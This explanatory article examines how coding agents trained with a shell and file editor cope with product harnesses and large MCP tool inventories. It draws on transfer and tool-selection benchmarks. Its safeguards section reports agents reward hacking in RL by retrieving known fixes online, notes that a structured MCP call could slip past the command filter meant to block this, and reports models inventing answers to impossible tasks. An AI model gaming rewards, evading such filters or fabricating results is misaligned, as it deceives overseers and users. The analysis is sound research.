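# Coding agents trained on a few tools and deployed with many: small training tool sets and large Model Context Protocol inventories

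## What tools does a coding agent have in training, and what do products add?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, editing them, running tests and using the results to choose its next step. The model itself only produces text, so every action goes through a tool, a function that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a call to it. This software is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold. It supplies the prompt and the tools, runs the calls, and manages the context, which is the text available to the model at a given moment.

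Developers often train coding agents with very few tools. A shell, which runs any command, and a file editor are enough for most work on a code repository. Products offer many more tools. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an application find and call tools provided by separate programs called MCP servers. A user can connect an agent to an issue tracker or a company database with a little configuration, and one server may add dozens of tools that the model did not train with.

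It is hard to measure how much this difference hurts performance, because connecting a server changes several things at once. The new tools have unfamiliar names and parameters, there are more tools to choose from, and their descriptions make the context longer. A model might handle any one of these changes well and another badly.

Suppose a developer trains a model with two tools, `shell` and `edit_file`. A programmer then uses that model in a code editor and connects the editor to four MCP servers, for an issue tracker, a web browser, a database and a documentation library. The programmer asks the model to fix the bug in ticket 412.

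### One tool call from start to finish

Before the model can call anything, the harness has to give it tool definitions, which are its only source of information about tools outside the training set. Each definition consists of a name, a description in prose, and a schema that lists the parameters and their types. The definition of `shell` might have a one-sentence description and a single parameter, `command`. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, the definitions go into the system message (the instructions that accompany the user's request) "in a syntax the model has been trained on". They count against the model's context limit, and OpenAI bills for them as input. *ToolDreamer* (Sengupta, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models in general receive tool schemas as extra tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

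In the example, the model receives the programmer's request and the tool definitions, including one for `get_issue`. It writes a structured call with the name `get_issue` and the argument `{"id": 412}`. Nothing happens outside the model until the harness parses the call and runs the function. The harness then adds the output to the context, with an identifier that links it to the call, and sends the full context back to the model, including the definitions. The model may now answer, or it may call `shell` to look for the file that the ticket mentions. One response can contain several calls. A long session repeats this loop many times, and the definitions take up room in the context each time.

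In *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the older of its two main interfaces, OpenAI warns that a model's tool calls sometimes contain invalid JSON (the data format of the arguments) or made-up parameters that the schema lacks, and it advises developers to check the arguments before running anything. Software can catch these errors, but a well-formed call to the wrong tool passes the same checks. Researchers therefore measure tool-selection accuracy, the share of decisions in which the model picks a suitable tool, separately from call validity and task completion.

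### How an MCP server's tools join the list

In the protocol's terms, the code editor in the example is the host. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host creates one client for each server, so the programmer's editor runs four clients. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request and gets back an array of tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema. The host then combines the arrays into one registry for the model, which the overview's sample code does with a loop that appends every server's tools to a single list. When the model calls `get_issue`, the host identifies the server that provides it, and the client for that server sends it a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.

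The model takes no part in that exchange. It writes the same kind of call for `get_issue` as for `shell`, and the harness translates it. MCP therefore does not in itself require the model to use a new call format.

It does bring in definitions that neither the model's developer nor the user wrote. Whoever built the issue-tracker server chose its tool names and decided how much to explain about them. Names only have to be unique within one server, so the tracker and the documentation library can both offer a tool called `search`, and the host has to resolve the conflict.

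The list of tools can also change while the agent is working. A server could already notify clients that its tools had changed in the first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024); under the July 2026 version, a client has to subscribe to these notices. The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers return their tools in a fixed order as long as the set stays the same, partly because a stable list lets model providers reuse cached work. An agent in training rarely has to handle such changes, since its two or three tools stay the same throughout an attempt.

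Under MCP, the host decides how much of the pooled tool list goes into the context. When GitHub (2025) brought MCP to Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio Code, Copilot sent the full list of available MCP tools along with the user's request. Many products have since adopted some form of tool search, which keeps most definitions out of the context until the agent, or a retriever acting for it, looks them up. OpenAI supports tool search from GPT-5.4 onwards. At first, only a deferred server's name and description are in the context, and the definitions of its individual tools load on demand. The tool inventory, meaning everything the agent can call in a session, may therefore be far larger than the number of definitions in its context.

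### What the model gets to practise on

There are two main ways to train an agent to use tools. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates recorded examples, usually successful attempts by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts, called rollouts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. Either way, the attempts take place inside a harness and can only include calls to the tools it offers. If the harness has only a shell and an editor, the model gets a lot of practice using them and choosing between them, but none at finding the right tool among forty irrelevant ones.

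Three open-source harnesses recur in research on coding agents, and their tool sets are small. mini-swe-agent gives the model only a shell. Its predecessor, SWE-agent, adds purpose-built commands for viewing, searching and editing files. OpenHands provides a shell, a file editor and a few other general-purpose tools, such as a Python interpreter and a browser.

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Microsoft-led project that trained models on such harnesses. The team used OpenHands and mini-swe-agent to collect 107,000 recorded attempts at software tasks from two large teacher models. They also kept useful stretches of failed attempts, whereas most earlier recipes discard failures entirely. After SFT and RL, one of the resulting models, built on a Qwen base with 30 billion parameters, solved 67.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from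 open-source projects. The test used mini-swe-agent, one of the harnesses used in training. This is a sensible way to measure coding skill, but it doesn't show how the same model would do with an issue tracker and a database attached.

The infrastructure described in *Orchard* suggests a practical reason for keeping training tools few. Each attempt runs in its own isolated container holding the repository and its dependencies, and large training runs need thousands of these containers at the same time. Shell commands and file edits work inside such a container without outside services. An issue-tracker tool would need a tracker behind it, with tickets that fit the task and a clean reset before every attempt, and many training containers have restricted network access. *Orchard* does not give this reason itself, but this inference from how the infrastructure works probably explains much of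 why training tool sets are small.

Small, fixed tool sets are common in training, but by 2026 they were not universal. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) describes generating training attempts with six harnesses: SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent, OpenHands, Anthropic's Claude Code, Alibaba's own Qwen Code, and Terminus, which works through a terminal session. The team used a larger Qwen model as the teacher and discarded attempts that failed the task or contained malformed tool calls. A model trained on this mixture has practised several ways of reading and editing files, which is relevant to the problem of differing tool interfaces. This training does less for the problem of choosing among many tools, because each harness has a small tool set and the model uses one harness at a time, so it may never have had to choose from a long list.

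OpenAI's public guides only partly describe how its models were trained to use tools. In its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, OpenAI says it trained both models to use tools natively within their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. That describes when the models call tools, while the remark quoted earlier, about a syntax the model has been trained on, describes the format of tool definitions and calls. Neither statement identifies the tools used in training, so neither shows whether the models trained with few tools or many.

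### What products add, and where they stop

A product's built-in tools can outnumber those in a training harness before anyone connects a server. GitHub counted about 40 built-in tools in Visual Studio Code, from command-line utilities to specialised tools for Jupyter notebooks, and later cut the default to a core of 13. Editor extensions can contribute tools too, as Visual Studio Code's *Understand tools in AI agents* explains. Tools from extensions and servers tend to be on by default, so an inventory can grow large without anyone deciding that it should.

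GitHub says some users have hundreds of tools once MCP servers are included. In *Regarding the quantity limit of MCP tools*, a thread on the forum of the rival code editor Cursor, one user mentions running more than 80. Another user, in *Tools limited to 40 total*, had connected a server for the issue tracker Jira so that the agent could read tickets, and complained that the server's full set of tools pushed them over Cursor's limit. It is probably typical for people to connect a server for one or two functions and get all of its tools. None of this is survey data, so it shows that inventories of this size exist but gives little indication of how many users have them.

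Several products have capped the number of tools, for different reasons, and outdated limits are still cited.

Cursor used to set a limit of 40 tools to protect quality. A reply on behalf of the company in *Increase the MCP tool* said that with more tools the AI "would struggle to effectively choose" among them. Cursor has since begun loading definitions as the agent needs them, and the user with more than 80 tools saw no warning. In *CLI - MCP Tool Limits?*, an exchange from the summer of 2026, a user found that Cursor's command-line version rejected a set of servers that the editor accepted. Cursor replied that the error came from a cap set by the model's provider, which now applied in place of Cursor's old limit. The command-line version was sending every definition in a single request, while the editor was sending far fewer. Cursor later changed the command-line version to load definitions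 on demand as well.

The figure of 128 comes from the model API. An older description of OpenAI's API, preserved in Bump.sh's *Create chat completion*, allows at most 128 functions per request. OpenAI's current reference gives no maximum, but this doesn't establish that the cap was removed. Microsoft lists 128 tools per request among its quotas for OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service. A support page that the testing-software company Katalon updated in April 2026, *Invalid 'tools': array too long*, reproduces the error that an Azure-hosted model returned for a list of 129. The cap was therefore probably still in force on Azure in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether it still applies on OpenAI's own service.

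An earlier version of the Visual Studio Code guide to agent tools also gave 128 tools as the maximum for any chat request. The newest version, *Use tools with agents*, no longer gives this as a general limit. It mentions the 128-tool error only in its troubleshooting notes for the older Local harness, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027.

An API's hard cap on tools is a poor guide to how many a model can handle well. OpenAI advises developers to aim for fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this "just a soft suggestion". That is less than a sixth of the number its API used to accept.

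### The example, before and after

Suppose that in the running example the issue tracker and the browser bring 20 tools each, the database 8 and the documentation library 2. These counts are invented, but they are modest by the standards above. To estimate how much context these tools use, we can take GitHub's figure for its command-line agent, where a few dozen definitions can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens before any work begins. If a few dozen means 40, a definition averages 250 to 500 tokens.

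| | In training | In the product |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can call | 2 | 52 |
| Names and parameters | `shell` and `edit_file` | The same two, plus 50 that four server developers wrote |
| Format of a call | The syntax used in training | The same, if the product keeps that syntax |
| Definitions in the context | Up to about 1,000 tokens | About 13,000 to 26,000 tokens without tool search |
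| The list during a session | Fixed | Can change |

Whether the row on call format applies depends on who serves the model. A company that both trains and serves a model can keep the call format the same in training and deployment. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it in another harness may get a mismatch. For example, mini-swe-agent originally had the model write its command in a fenced block of text instead of a structured call. A model trained only on that format would have to produce JSON arguments in most products.

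Connecting the servers doesn't change the model's weights, the repository or its tests. Most of the work on ticket 412 is still finding the faulty code, changing it and running the tests, all of which the agent can do with `shell` and `edit_file`. It could also use the shell in place of some of the new tools, since many trackers and databases have command-line programs. If the agent does worse after the programmer connects the servers, the cause can't be the loss of its old tools, because it still has them.

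The programmer changes everything in the table at once, but a researcher can change one thing at a time. To test the effect of the interface alone, the researcher can rename `shell` and `edit_file` and rearrange their parameters while keeping the count at two. To test the effect of a larger inventory, the researcher can add 50 distractor tools, which are available but not needed for the task. Their definitions also add thousands of tokens to the context, so separating the two effects requires another comparison, in which the agent keeps its two tools and the researcher adds the same amount of unrelated text.

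## Does skill learned with one tool interface carry over to another?

In most experiments on coding agents, researchers train a model in one harness and test it in another. The bugs, the repositories and the skill the agent needs stay the same, but everything between the model and the repository changes at once: the tools' names and parameters, the call syntax, the layout of the results, and the instructions in the prompt. A smaller change, such as renaming two tools and rearranging their parameters, would isolate the effect of the interface.

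Skill learned in one harness does not always carry over completely to another. When a model is trained in a single harness, its scores can differ between harnesses by much more than the harnesses' suitability for the tasks would explain.

### Training in one harness and testing in another

The cleanest comparison comes from the Orchard project. Peng and colleagues had one teacher model, MiniMax-M2.5, attempt bug-fixing tasks from the same collection in mini-swe-agent and in OpenHands. They took about 12,000 successful attempts from each harness and trained one model on each set, with the same settings and with SFT only. The paper doesn't name the base model next to the results. The experiment belongs to a series on the team's Qwen3 agent, so the base was probably Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Both models then attempted SWE-bench Verified in both harnesses, and solved these shares of the problems:

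| Harness in training | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Harness quality can't explain the drops, because the two matched scores are within five points of each other. The fall from 57.9% to 19.0% seems odd at first, because that model had learned to fix bugs through a shell and OpenHands also provides one.

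The Qwen model solved 22.0% of the problems in OpenHands before any of this training. The difference between that and the 19.0% solved after training in mini-swe-agent is 15 problems out of 500 and may be chance. If the 22.0% came from the base model, training on 12,000 successful attempts in mini-swe-agent had no measurable effect on its performance in OpenHands. Peng and colleagues give no score for the untrained model in mini-swe-agent, so it is unclear how much of the 28.0% solved there after training in OpenHands was due to the training.

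Orchard also tested three finished open models in agents including Kimi-CLI, a command-line agent from Moonshot AI that none of the three had used in training. Scale-SWE, whose developers reported 64.0% in OpenHands, produced malformed calls in both mini-swe-agent and Kimi-CLI and got no score in either. OpenSWE-32B solved 54.9% of tasks in mini-swe-agent and 3.6% in Kimi-CLI. Orchard's own model, trained in both mini-swe-agent and OpenHands, solved 64.3% in mini-swe-agent, 62.1% in OpenHands and 45.0% in Kimi-CLI.

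These comparisons are less controlled than the matrix because the models differ in size and training data. Peng and colleagues also ran their rivals' models themselves, so a run of malformed calls could come from the setup rather than the model. The paper lists OpenSWE-32B's published 62.4% under OpenHands in one table and under SWE-agent in another. This makes the size of the model's first drop uncertain, but its collapse in Kimi-CLI is too large for the discrepancy to matter.

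Much smaller differences between harnesses may also make training data less useful. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a system that alternately improves a harness and a model. In each round, a search proposes ten variants of the harness, with changes to prompts, tools or the handling of results, and successful attempts from these variants can serve as training examples. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, and the system used 102 held-out terminal tasks to decide whether to keep an update. Training on 149 to 308 successes per round, pooled from all the variants, never produced a model worth keeping, whereas training on 30 to 50 attempts that matched the chosen variant added six solved tasks over the run.

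Repeated evaluations in that project varied by about two tasks, so a gain of six is probably real but not large. A model with 4 billion parameters gained nothing from SFT on matched examples either, so the evidence for the contrast comes only from the 9-billion model. *CoTrace* also reports that gains from training hold in the harness that produced the data and degrade in others. On outside benchmarks, many failures in an unfamiliar harness were procedural, with the agent hitting execution faults early or ending without delivering a patch. This suggests that a model can keep much of its ability to solve the problem and still fail to deliver the solution.

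Tan, Zhang and colleagues (*SKT*, 2026) trained models to use Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B-IT, on successful attempts from two harnesses, OpenCode and DeepAgents. Scores rose by 3.2 to 18.9 points in all 16 comparisons where the training and test harnesses matched. They also tested the models across harnesses and report that the gains extend beyond a single agent interface.

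Tan and colleagues' result is more encouraging than Orchard's matrix. There are two possible reasons, neither directly tested. Finding and following written instructions may depend less on the exact tools than editing code does. Tan and colleagues also trained for only one pass over their data, while Orchard's main recipe makes five, and more repetition gives a model more chance to learn habits specific to one harness.

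### Which direction works better

In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the Qwen Team found limited transfer between harnesses at an earlier stage, mid-training, in which a model continues its general pretraining on data closer to its eventual use. The team plotted scores on real software tasks against the amount of mid-training data from a given harness. More data from one harness steadily improved scores in that harness but did much less for scores in another.

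The two teams disagree about which direction transfers better. Qwen reports that training in OpenHands transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while training in SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands. Qwen attributes this to OpenHands being highly specialised for software tasks. In Orchard's matrix, OpenHands is the better starting point. The model trained in OpenHands kept 28.0% in mini-swe-agent, while the model trained in mini-swe-agent kept 19.0% in OpenHands. Peng and colleagues suggest that OpenHands attempts expose a model to richer tools and more structured results.

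The two results aren't directly comparable, because Qwen paired OpenHands with SWE-agent and Orchard paired it with mini-swe-agent, which has different tools despite the similar name. A model trained in OpenHands has already practised with a shell, which is nearly all that mini-swe-agent requires, but a model trained in mini-swe-agent has not practised with OpenHands' file editor. A model moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands has at least used specialised file tools, while one moving the other way has to learn a new set of commands. Both results could be right if transfer works better when the new harness requires little that the model didn't practise in the old one.

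The training stage also differs, since Qwen varied the amount of data in mid-training and Orchard fine-tuned on a fixed 12,000 attempts. There is no score for the untrained model in mini-swe-agent, so the gap between 28.0% and 19.0% might show only that mini-swe-agent is the easier harness for a model trained on neither. The evidence is too thin to recommend training in one harness over the other.

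### How finished models fare across harnesses

Large finished models are much steadier than the models in Orchard's matrix. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives their scores on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses, with up to 300 turns per attempt:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-swe-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
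| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | No reliable result |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Sonnet's scores vary the most across the three harnesses, by 7.6 points. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was trained in all three, varies the least, by 0.7 points. That fits the idea that familiarity with a harness matters, but Opus's scores vary almost as little, and the report doesn't show which harnesses Anthropic used in training.

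Scores varied more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks for agents. Sonnet solved 51.7% of them in Terminus, 41.6% in Claude Code and 37.1% in Qwen Code. It did best in Terminus even though Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, which suggests that familiarity doesn't decide the score. Qwen3-Coder-Next also did better in Terminus, solving 34% to 36% of the tasks there and 25.8% in Qwen Code, although it was trained in both.

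Some harnesses are evidently better suited to these tasks, whatever a model has practised, so changing harness can even raise a model's score. In Orchard's separate work on personal-assistant agents, Peng and colleagues moved a trained model to a stronger harness at test time, and the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 59.6% to 73.9%. A ten-point drop in a new harness is therefore weak evidence of poor transfer unless we also know how a model trained in that harness would score. Orchard's matrix includes that comparison, which makes it stronger evidence about transfer than a list of scores across harnesses.

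### What fails to carry over

Moving an agent to a different harness changes the call format, the tool names, the format of the results and the order in which it makes sense to use the tools. An agent can adapt to some of these changes and fail to adapt to others, and some matter more than others for an agent with MCP servers.

Call format is the easiest to test, because a call either meets the specification or doesn't. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a benchmark built from the prompts and call formats of five products. The model has to produce a call that exactly follows the format described in the prompt. The report lists Qwen Code, Trae, OpenCode, Cline and KiloCode as examples of such products, but doesn't give scores by product name. GPT-5.2 averaged 49.3%, with 84.0% on one format and 14.0% on another. GLM-4.7 scored 100% on one format and zero on another. Claude Sonnet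 4.5 averaged 85.4%, Qwen3-Coder-Next 92.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 93.7%.

Qwen used in-house benchmarks to guide the model's training, so the model's high score is unsurprising. GPT-5.2's low score doesn't mean it fails in OpenAI's own interface. The risk is to products that describe a custom format in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it.

Qwen ran Terminus on Terminal-Bench in two versions, one with XML-style calls and one with JSON, which is a rare test of format on its own. Sonnet scored the same in both, and Opus differed by about one point. Kimi-K2.5 scored 38.8% with XML and 49.4% with JSON, while GLM-4.7 scored 44.9% with XML and 37.1% with JSON. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so some of this is noise, but the opposite signs suggest that neither format is better for every model. A known drawback of JSON for code is that line breaks and quotation marks inside a long argument need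 escape characters, which give the model more chances to make mistakes. Qwen designed an XML-style format to avoid this, and also trained its model on many formats.

The other causes are easier to examine in a setting where researchers can change one thing at a time. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one for *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* Their agent has 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, measuring distances and calculating ticket prices. A typical task gives a phone number and asks for the place's coordinates, so the agent must first look up the name and then use it to find the location. The researchers replaced real names and phone numbers with random ones so that the model had to use the tools. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and another with RL until each did well, and then altered the environment.

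Neither copy of the model did much worse when the researchers renamed the field that holds a call's arguments, or when they separately converted JSON results into Markdown tables or plain text logs. This is compatible with the failures in Qwen's benchmark, because renaming one field is a much smaller change than adopting a new syntax for the whole call.

Unexpected content in a tool's result was harder to handle. In one test, the result contained a notice that a tool was obsolete, along with the name of its replacement. The RL model usually switched to the replacement, but the SFT model tended to continue as though the call had worked and make up the answer it needed for the next step. The SFT model's accuracy was 45 to 48 points lower than in the unaltered environment. SFT examples usually show successful calls, so the model gets little practice with results that should change its plan.

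Tool names also mattered, again more for the SFT model. The researchers tried synonyms, added meaningless suffixes, and replaced names with random identifiers, so that only the description indicated what a tool did. In the harshest test, they kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool. The SFT model's accuracy fell 50 to 68 points below its normal level, and the untrained model's fell about 30. The RL model made fewer invalid calls and kept more of its accuracy. Lv and colleagues think SFT had taught the model to associate each tool's name with the situations in which it appeared, while RL, which penalises wrong calls, had pushed the model to read descriptions.

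Larger models can also call tools that aren't available. When preparing Orchard's training data, Peng and colleagues had to discard attempts in which Qwen3.5-397B called tools that OpenHands doesn't define. They don't explain these calls, but the model may have learned to make them in another harness.

RL stopped helping when the required order of tool calls changed. In training, the agent might need the result of one tool before it could call another. At test time, the researchers reversed this dependency and said so in the documentation. The SFT and RL models both often repeated the order they had memorised, and their accuracy fell steeply. The SFT model fell 28 to 40 points below its usual level, while the untrained model fell only 8.5 points, although it may have had less accuracy to lose. RL had taught its model to cope with new names and changed rules, and even to replace a chain of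 calls with a single combined tool when one became available, but not to work out a new order.

The researchers then mixed altered attempts into the SFT data. Training on attempts with renamed tools cut the loss from the misleading name from 50.4 to 14.9 points and the loss from the reversed order from 28.0 to 10.6. It helped much less when a result pointed to a different tool. Training on attempts with unexpected results cut that loss to 3.2 points but left the loss from the reversed order almost unchanged. The memorised order seems to be partly tied to the tools' names, while ignoring results seems to be a separate habit.

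These results all come from one model with 7 billion parameters in an artificial setting, and today's large models may follow tool descriptions far more closely. The kinds of failure probably carry over to other models and settings better than the exact numbers do.

The agent working on ticket 412 keeps its two old tools and may keep its call syntax, so Orchard's drops of 25 to 39 points would be a poor forecast of the effect of connecting a server. The agent still has to work out what the tracker's and database's tools do and in what order to call them. An agent used to searching the code first may do so even when, according to the tracker's documentation, it should start by fetching the ticket.

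These studies change the interface but don't add hundreds of tools. Lv and colleagues use a dozen, and the standard coding harnesses have only a handful. We therefore can't infer from the performance losses in these studies how well a model handles a long list of tools.

### Whether safeguards carry over

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to respect the permissions a user has set. If bug-fixing skill can depend on the harness, this behaviour might depend on it too. None of the five studies tests whether an agent that refuses a harmful request or respects a permission with one set of tools would do the same with another. Their benchmarks measure outcomes such as solved tasks and valid calls.

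In the closest result, the SFT model often called a tool whose description forbade its use. A company might put a restriction in a tool's description. But the test measured whether the model reads descriptions, and it involved no harmful request and no permission from a user.

Lv and colleagues also measured refusals, meaning how often a model admits that a task is impossible. When a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative, the untrained model refused in 12.2% of cases. After ordinary SFT, it refused in at most 0.3%. The RL model often noticed the failure but made up an answer anyway, probably because every task in its training had a solution. Practice with renamed tools raised the SFT refusal rate only to 2.1%, whereas examples of refusing raised it to 99.2%. These figures don't measure whether a model would decline a harmful task, but they show that training on successful tool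 use can reduce a model's willingness to stop when a task is impossible, and that practice with new tool names doesn't restore it.

Other safeguards are part of the harness, and these can depend more obviously on particular tools. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes one used during reinforcement learning. Many training tasks came from public repositories, where the real fix was already online. As training went on, agents found ways to retrieve the fix and collect the reward without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Agents need the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team couldn't cut it off. Instead, the team blocked any tool call that combined a repository link with a network command, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After inspecting attempts by hand, the team reported that the cheating had effectively stopped.

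That rule suits an agent that reaches the network by typing commands. An MCP server for a code-hosting site could return the same fix through a structured call with no such command, which a filter on the wording of commands would probably miss. Qwen doesn't claim that the rule covers this case. A team that adds such a server would need to restrict access to the fix itself, whichever tool the agent uses.

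## How does tool choice change as more tools are added?

The programmer's four servers add 50 tools to the two the agent was trained on. Since 2025, several teams have tested the effect of longer tool lists by adding tools while keeping the request and the correct tool the same. Accuracy usually falls as the list grows, but the drop ranges from almost nothing in some models to almost complete failure in others.

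### Where the losses of 7% to 85% come from

The most-cited range comes from *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025). *LongFuncEval* took 858 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model writes the right call, and surrounded the correct function with others drawn at random from the same benchmark until the prompt reached a chosen length. The shortest prompts, at about 8,000 tokens, held 49 tools on average. Longer ones held 102, 207 and 417, and the longest, at 120,000 tokens, held 741. The score compares the model's call with the correct one, so either a wrong tool or a wrong argument counts as a failure.

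Most of the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, were clearly less accurate with 417 and 741 tools. On the simplest requests, accuracy fell from 93% at best to 22% at worst for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 92% to 12% for BitAgent-8B, a small model built for tool calls. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o fell only from 94% to 76%. On another set of requests, it was the only model that didn't get worse with the longest lists.

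The headline range of 7% to 85% leaves out Mistral-large, which did worst. With 741 tools, it often produced rambling text instead of a call, or shortened a function's name so the call didn't match. The exact ends of the range don't appear in the paper's results tables, and the tables give different lowest scores for several models. On the simplest requests, the tables differ by two or three points for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, but by about 30 for Mistral-large and QwQ-32B. The general pattern holds despite these problems, though the precise percentages may be unreliable.

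Later papers tend to repeat the range without the conditions it was measured under. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that accuracy falls as the number of tools grows, with losses "of up to 85%". The 85% figure comes from an older open model choosing from several hundred tools with its context nearly full, so it is a poor predictor of how a current model would perform with 52 tools.

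### What the figures of 43% and 14% compare

Gan and Sun (2025), in *RAG-MCP*, compared ways of presenting the same pool of MCP servers to a model. The model selected the correct server 43.13% of the time when a search program picked the best match and showed the model only that server's description, 18.20% with a simple keyword filter, and 13.62% when the prompt contained every description. Retrieval thus roughly tripled accuracy compared with including every description. A popular claim, repeated by Pilarinos (2026) in the company blog post *MCP Tool Overload*, is that accuracy in this project fell from 43% to under 14% as the number of tools grew. That is wrong, because the number of servers did not change.

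Even the correct version rests on little evidence. Gan and Sun tested one model, Alibaba's qwen-max-0125 from January 2025, on web-search tasks, with 20 trials per method. No whole number of successes in 20 trials gives the 43.13% they report for the retrieval method, and they don't explain the figure. They also don't say how many servers this comparison included. The prompt with every description averaged 2,134 tokens, enough for about 13 tools of the size in LongFuncEval, so either the pool was small or the descriptions were very short. Because the retrieval method left the model with one server to choose from, its 43% mostly measures how well the search program chose that server.

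Gan and Sun varied the number of servers in a separate stress test. Each list combined one suitable server with others drawn at random from a public registry, up to a total of 11,100. Success was above 90% when the right server was at a position under 30, mixed between 31 and 70, and rare beyond about 100. This resembles the curve that the blogs describe, but it is hard to interpret. Gan and Sun describe the model as choosing from the whole list, yet they attribute the failures to retrieval. They also put the registry at "over 4,400" servers, which is less than half the length of the longest list.

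### Why random and similar distractors give different results

ToolDreamer found almost no decline as tools were added. In an appendix, Sengupta and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, both released in spring 2025, on requests from the SealTools dataset. They padded each tool list with randomly chosen irrelevant tools and shuffled the order. Both models' scores, which required the right tool and suitable arguments, stayed roughly level from 10 tools up to the largest list each model could take. That was about 50 tools for Qwen3, which filled its 32,000-token context, and 128 for GPT-4.1, which was the API's cap.

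Random distractors make a test easy. If the request is to fetch ticket 412, the distractors might be a currency converter, a recipe search and a function for prime factors. Only one tool handles tickets, and adding another 50 random tools would make it barely harder to pick. Servers for software work overlap far more, because the issue tracker, browser, database and documentation library may all have tools for searching or for fetching a record.

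A random list can still become hard to choose from if it is long enough. Suppose that 1 in 200 tools in the pool could be mistaken for the right one. A list of 10 tools would then contain 0.05 such tools on average, a list of 128 about 0.6, and a list of 741 nearly 4. This may partly explain why losses in LongFuncEval appeared only with long lists. It may also explain why Gan and Sun saw trouble with much shorter ones, since a public registry probably contains many servers that can search the web. They attribute the mixed results between positions 31 and 70 to overlapping descriptions.

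Similar tools don't always confuse a model, though. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented office tasks with 8, 32 or 128 tools in view. The added tools were near-copies of the ones needed, and differed only in the workspace, region or collection they covered. The instructions explained how to match the right tools to the request, so there was always a correct choice. Across 21 configurations, each a current model with a particular provider and settings, going from 8 to 128 tools lowered task success by 12.3 points on average. But eight configurations never ran out of space for their answers, and their scores changed by less than three points in either direction.

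For those eight, similarity between tools did little harm as long as the request made clear which tool was right. This benchmark deliberately excludes lists in which two tools both seem to fit the request, so it doesn't test how ambiguity affects tool choice.

### When the model runs out of space to answer

Most of the 12.3-point loss came from responses being cut off rather than from the model picking the wrong tool. The harness limited each response to 1,024 tokens, including reasoning in many configurations, and ended the attempt if a response hit that limit. This happened in 1.6% of attempts with 8 tools and 13.6% with 128. Of the 411 attempts cut off with 128 tools, 391 ended before the model had called any tool. Where the provider reported reasoning separately, most of the truncated first responses with 128 tools contained only reasoning.

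Xu and colleagues then reran the six configurations with the most cut-off answers, using a limit 16 times higher. Their average loss shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. Because the models, tasks and tools stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the limit caused most of the loss in those six. The limit doesn't explain every loss, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped 18.1 points although it hit the limit in under 1% of its attempts with 128 tools.

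A grader can easily misclassify a failure to call any tool as a bad choice of tool. Xu and colleagues' grader checks a list of requirements in order and records the first one that an attempt fails. It labelled 849 failures as tool-selection errors, but the model had made no call in any of them.

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song et al., 2026), a paper from Alibaba Cloud, reports that larger tool sets led to more unsuitable tool choices and malformed calls. The share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8.0% to 19.0%. The team compares this to models' tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. Truncated answers could produce the same pattern, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that models become reluctant to use tools. The paper's text gives the two rates without the corresponding tool counts, so we can't tell how fast the problem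 grows.

Li and colleagues report a clearer curve for Qwen3.6-plus on ToolBench, a public benchmark of tool use. With every tool in the prompt, the model picked the right one 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640, so its error rate nearly tripled. A recent model can still lose a good deal of accuracy with hundreds of tools, though this decline is much gentler than that of most models in LongFuncEval.

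### How many tokens a tool costs

The same number of tools can take up very different amounts of context. Li and colleagues measured 120 tools for managing private networks on Alibaba's cloud. The definitions took more than 166,000 tokens in two Qwen models, or about 1,380 per tool. They took about 56,000 tokens, or 470 per tool, with a more efficient tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). The functions in LongFuncEval averaged about 160 tokens. The near-copies in ToolBottleneckBench averaged 431 bytes, or about 110 tokens at the usual four bytes per token.

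The last column applies these averages to the running example, with its 52 tools:

| Tool definitions | Tokens per tool | Tokens for 52 tools |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBottleneckBench, near-copies | about 110 | 5,700 |
| LongFuncEval, benchmark functions | about 160 | 8,400 |
| Alibaba network tools, efficient tokenizer | about 470 | 24,000 |
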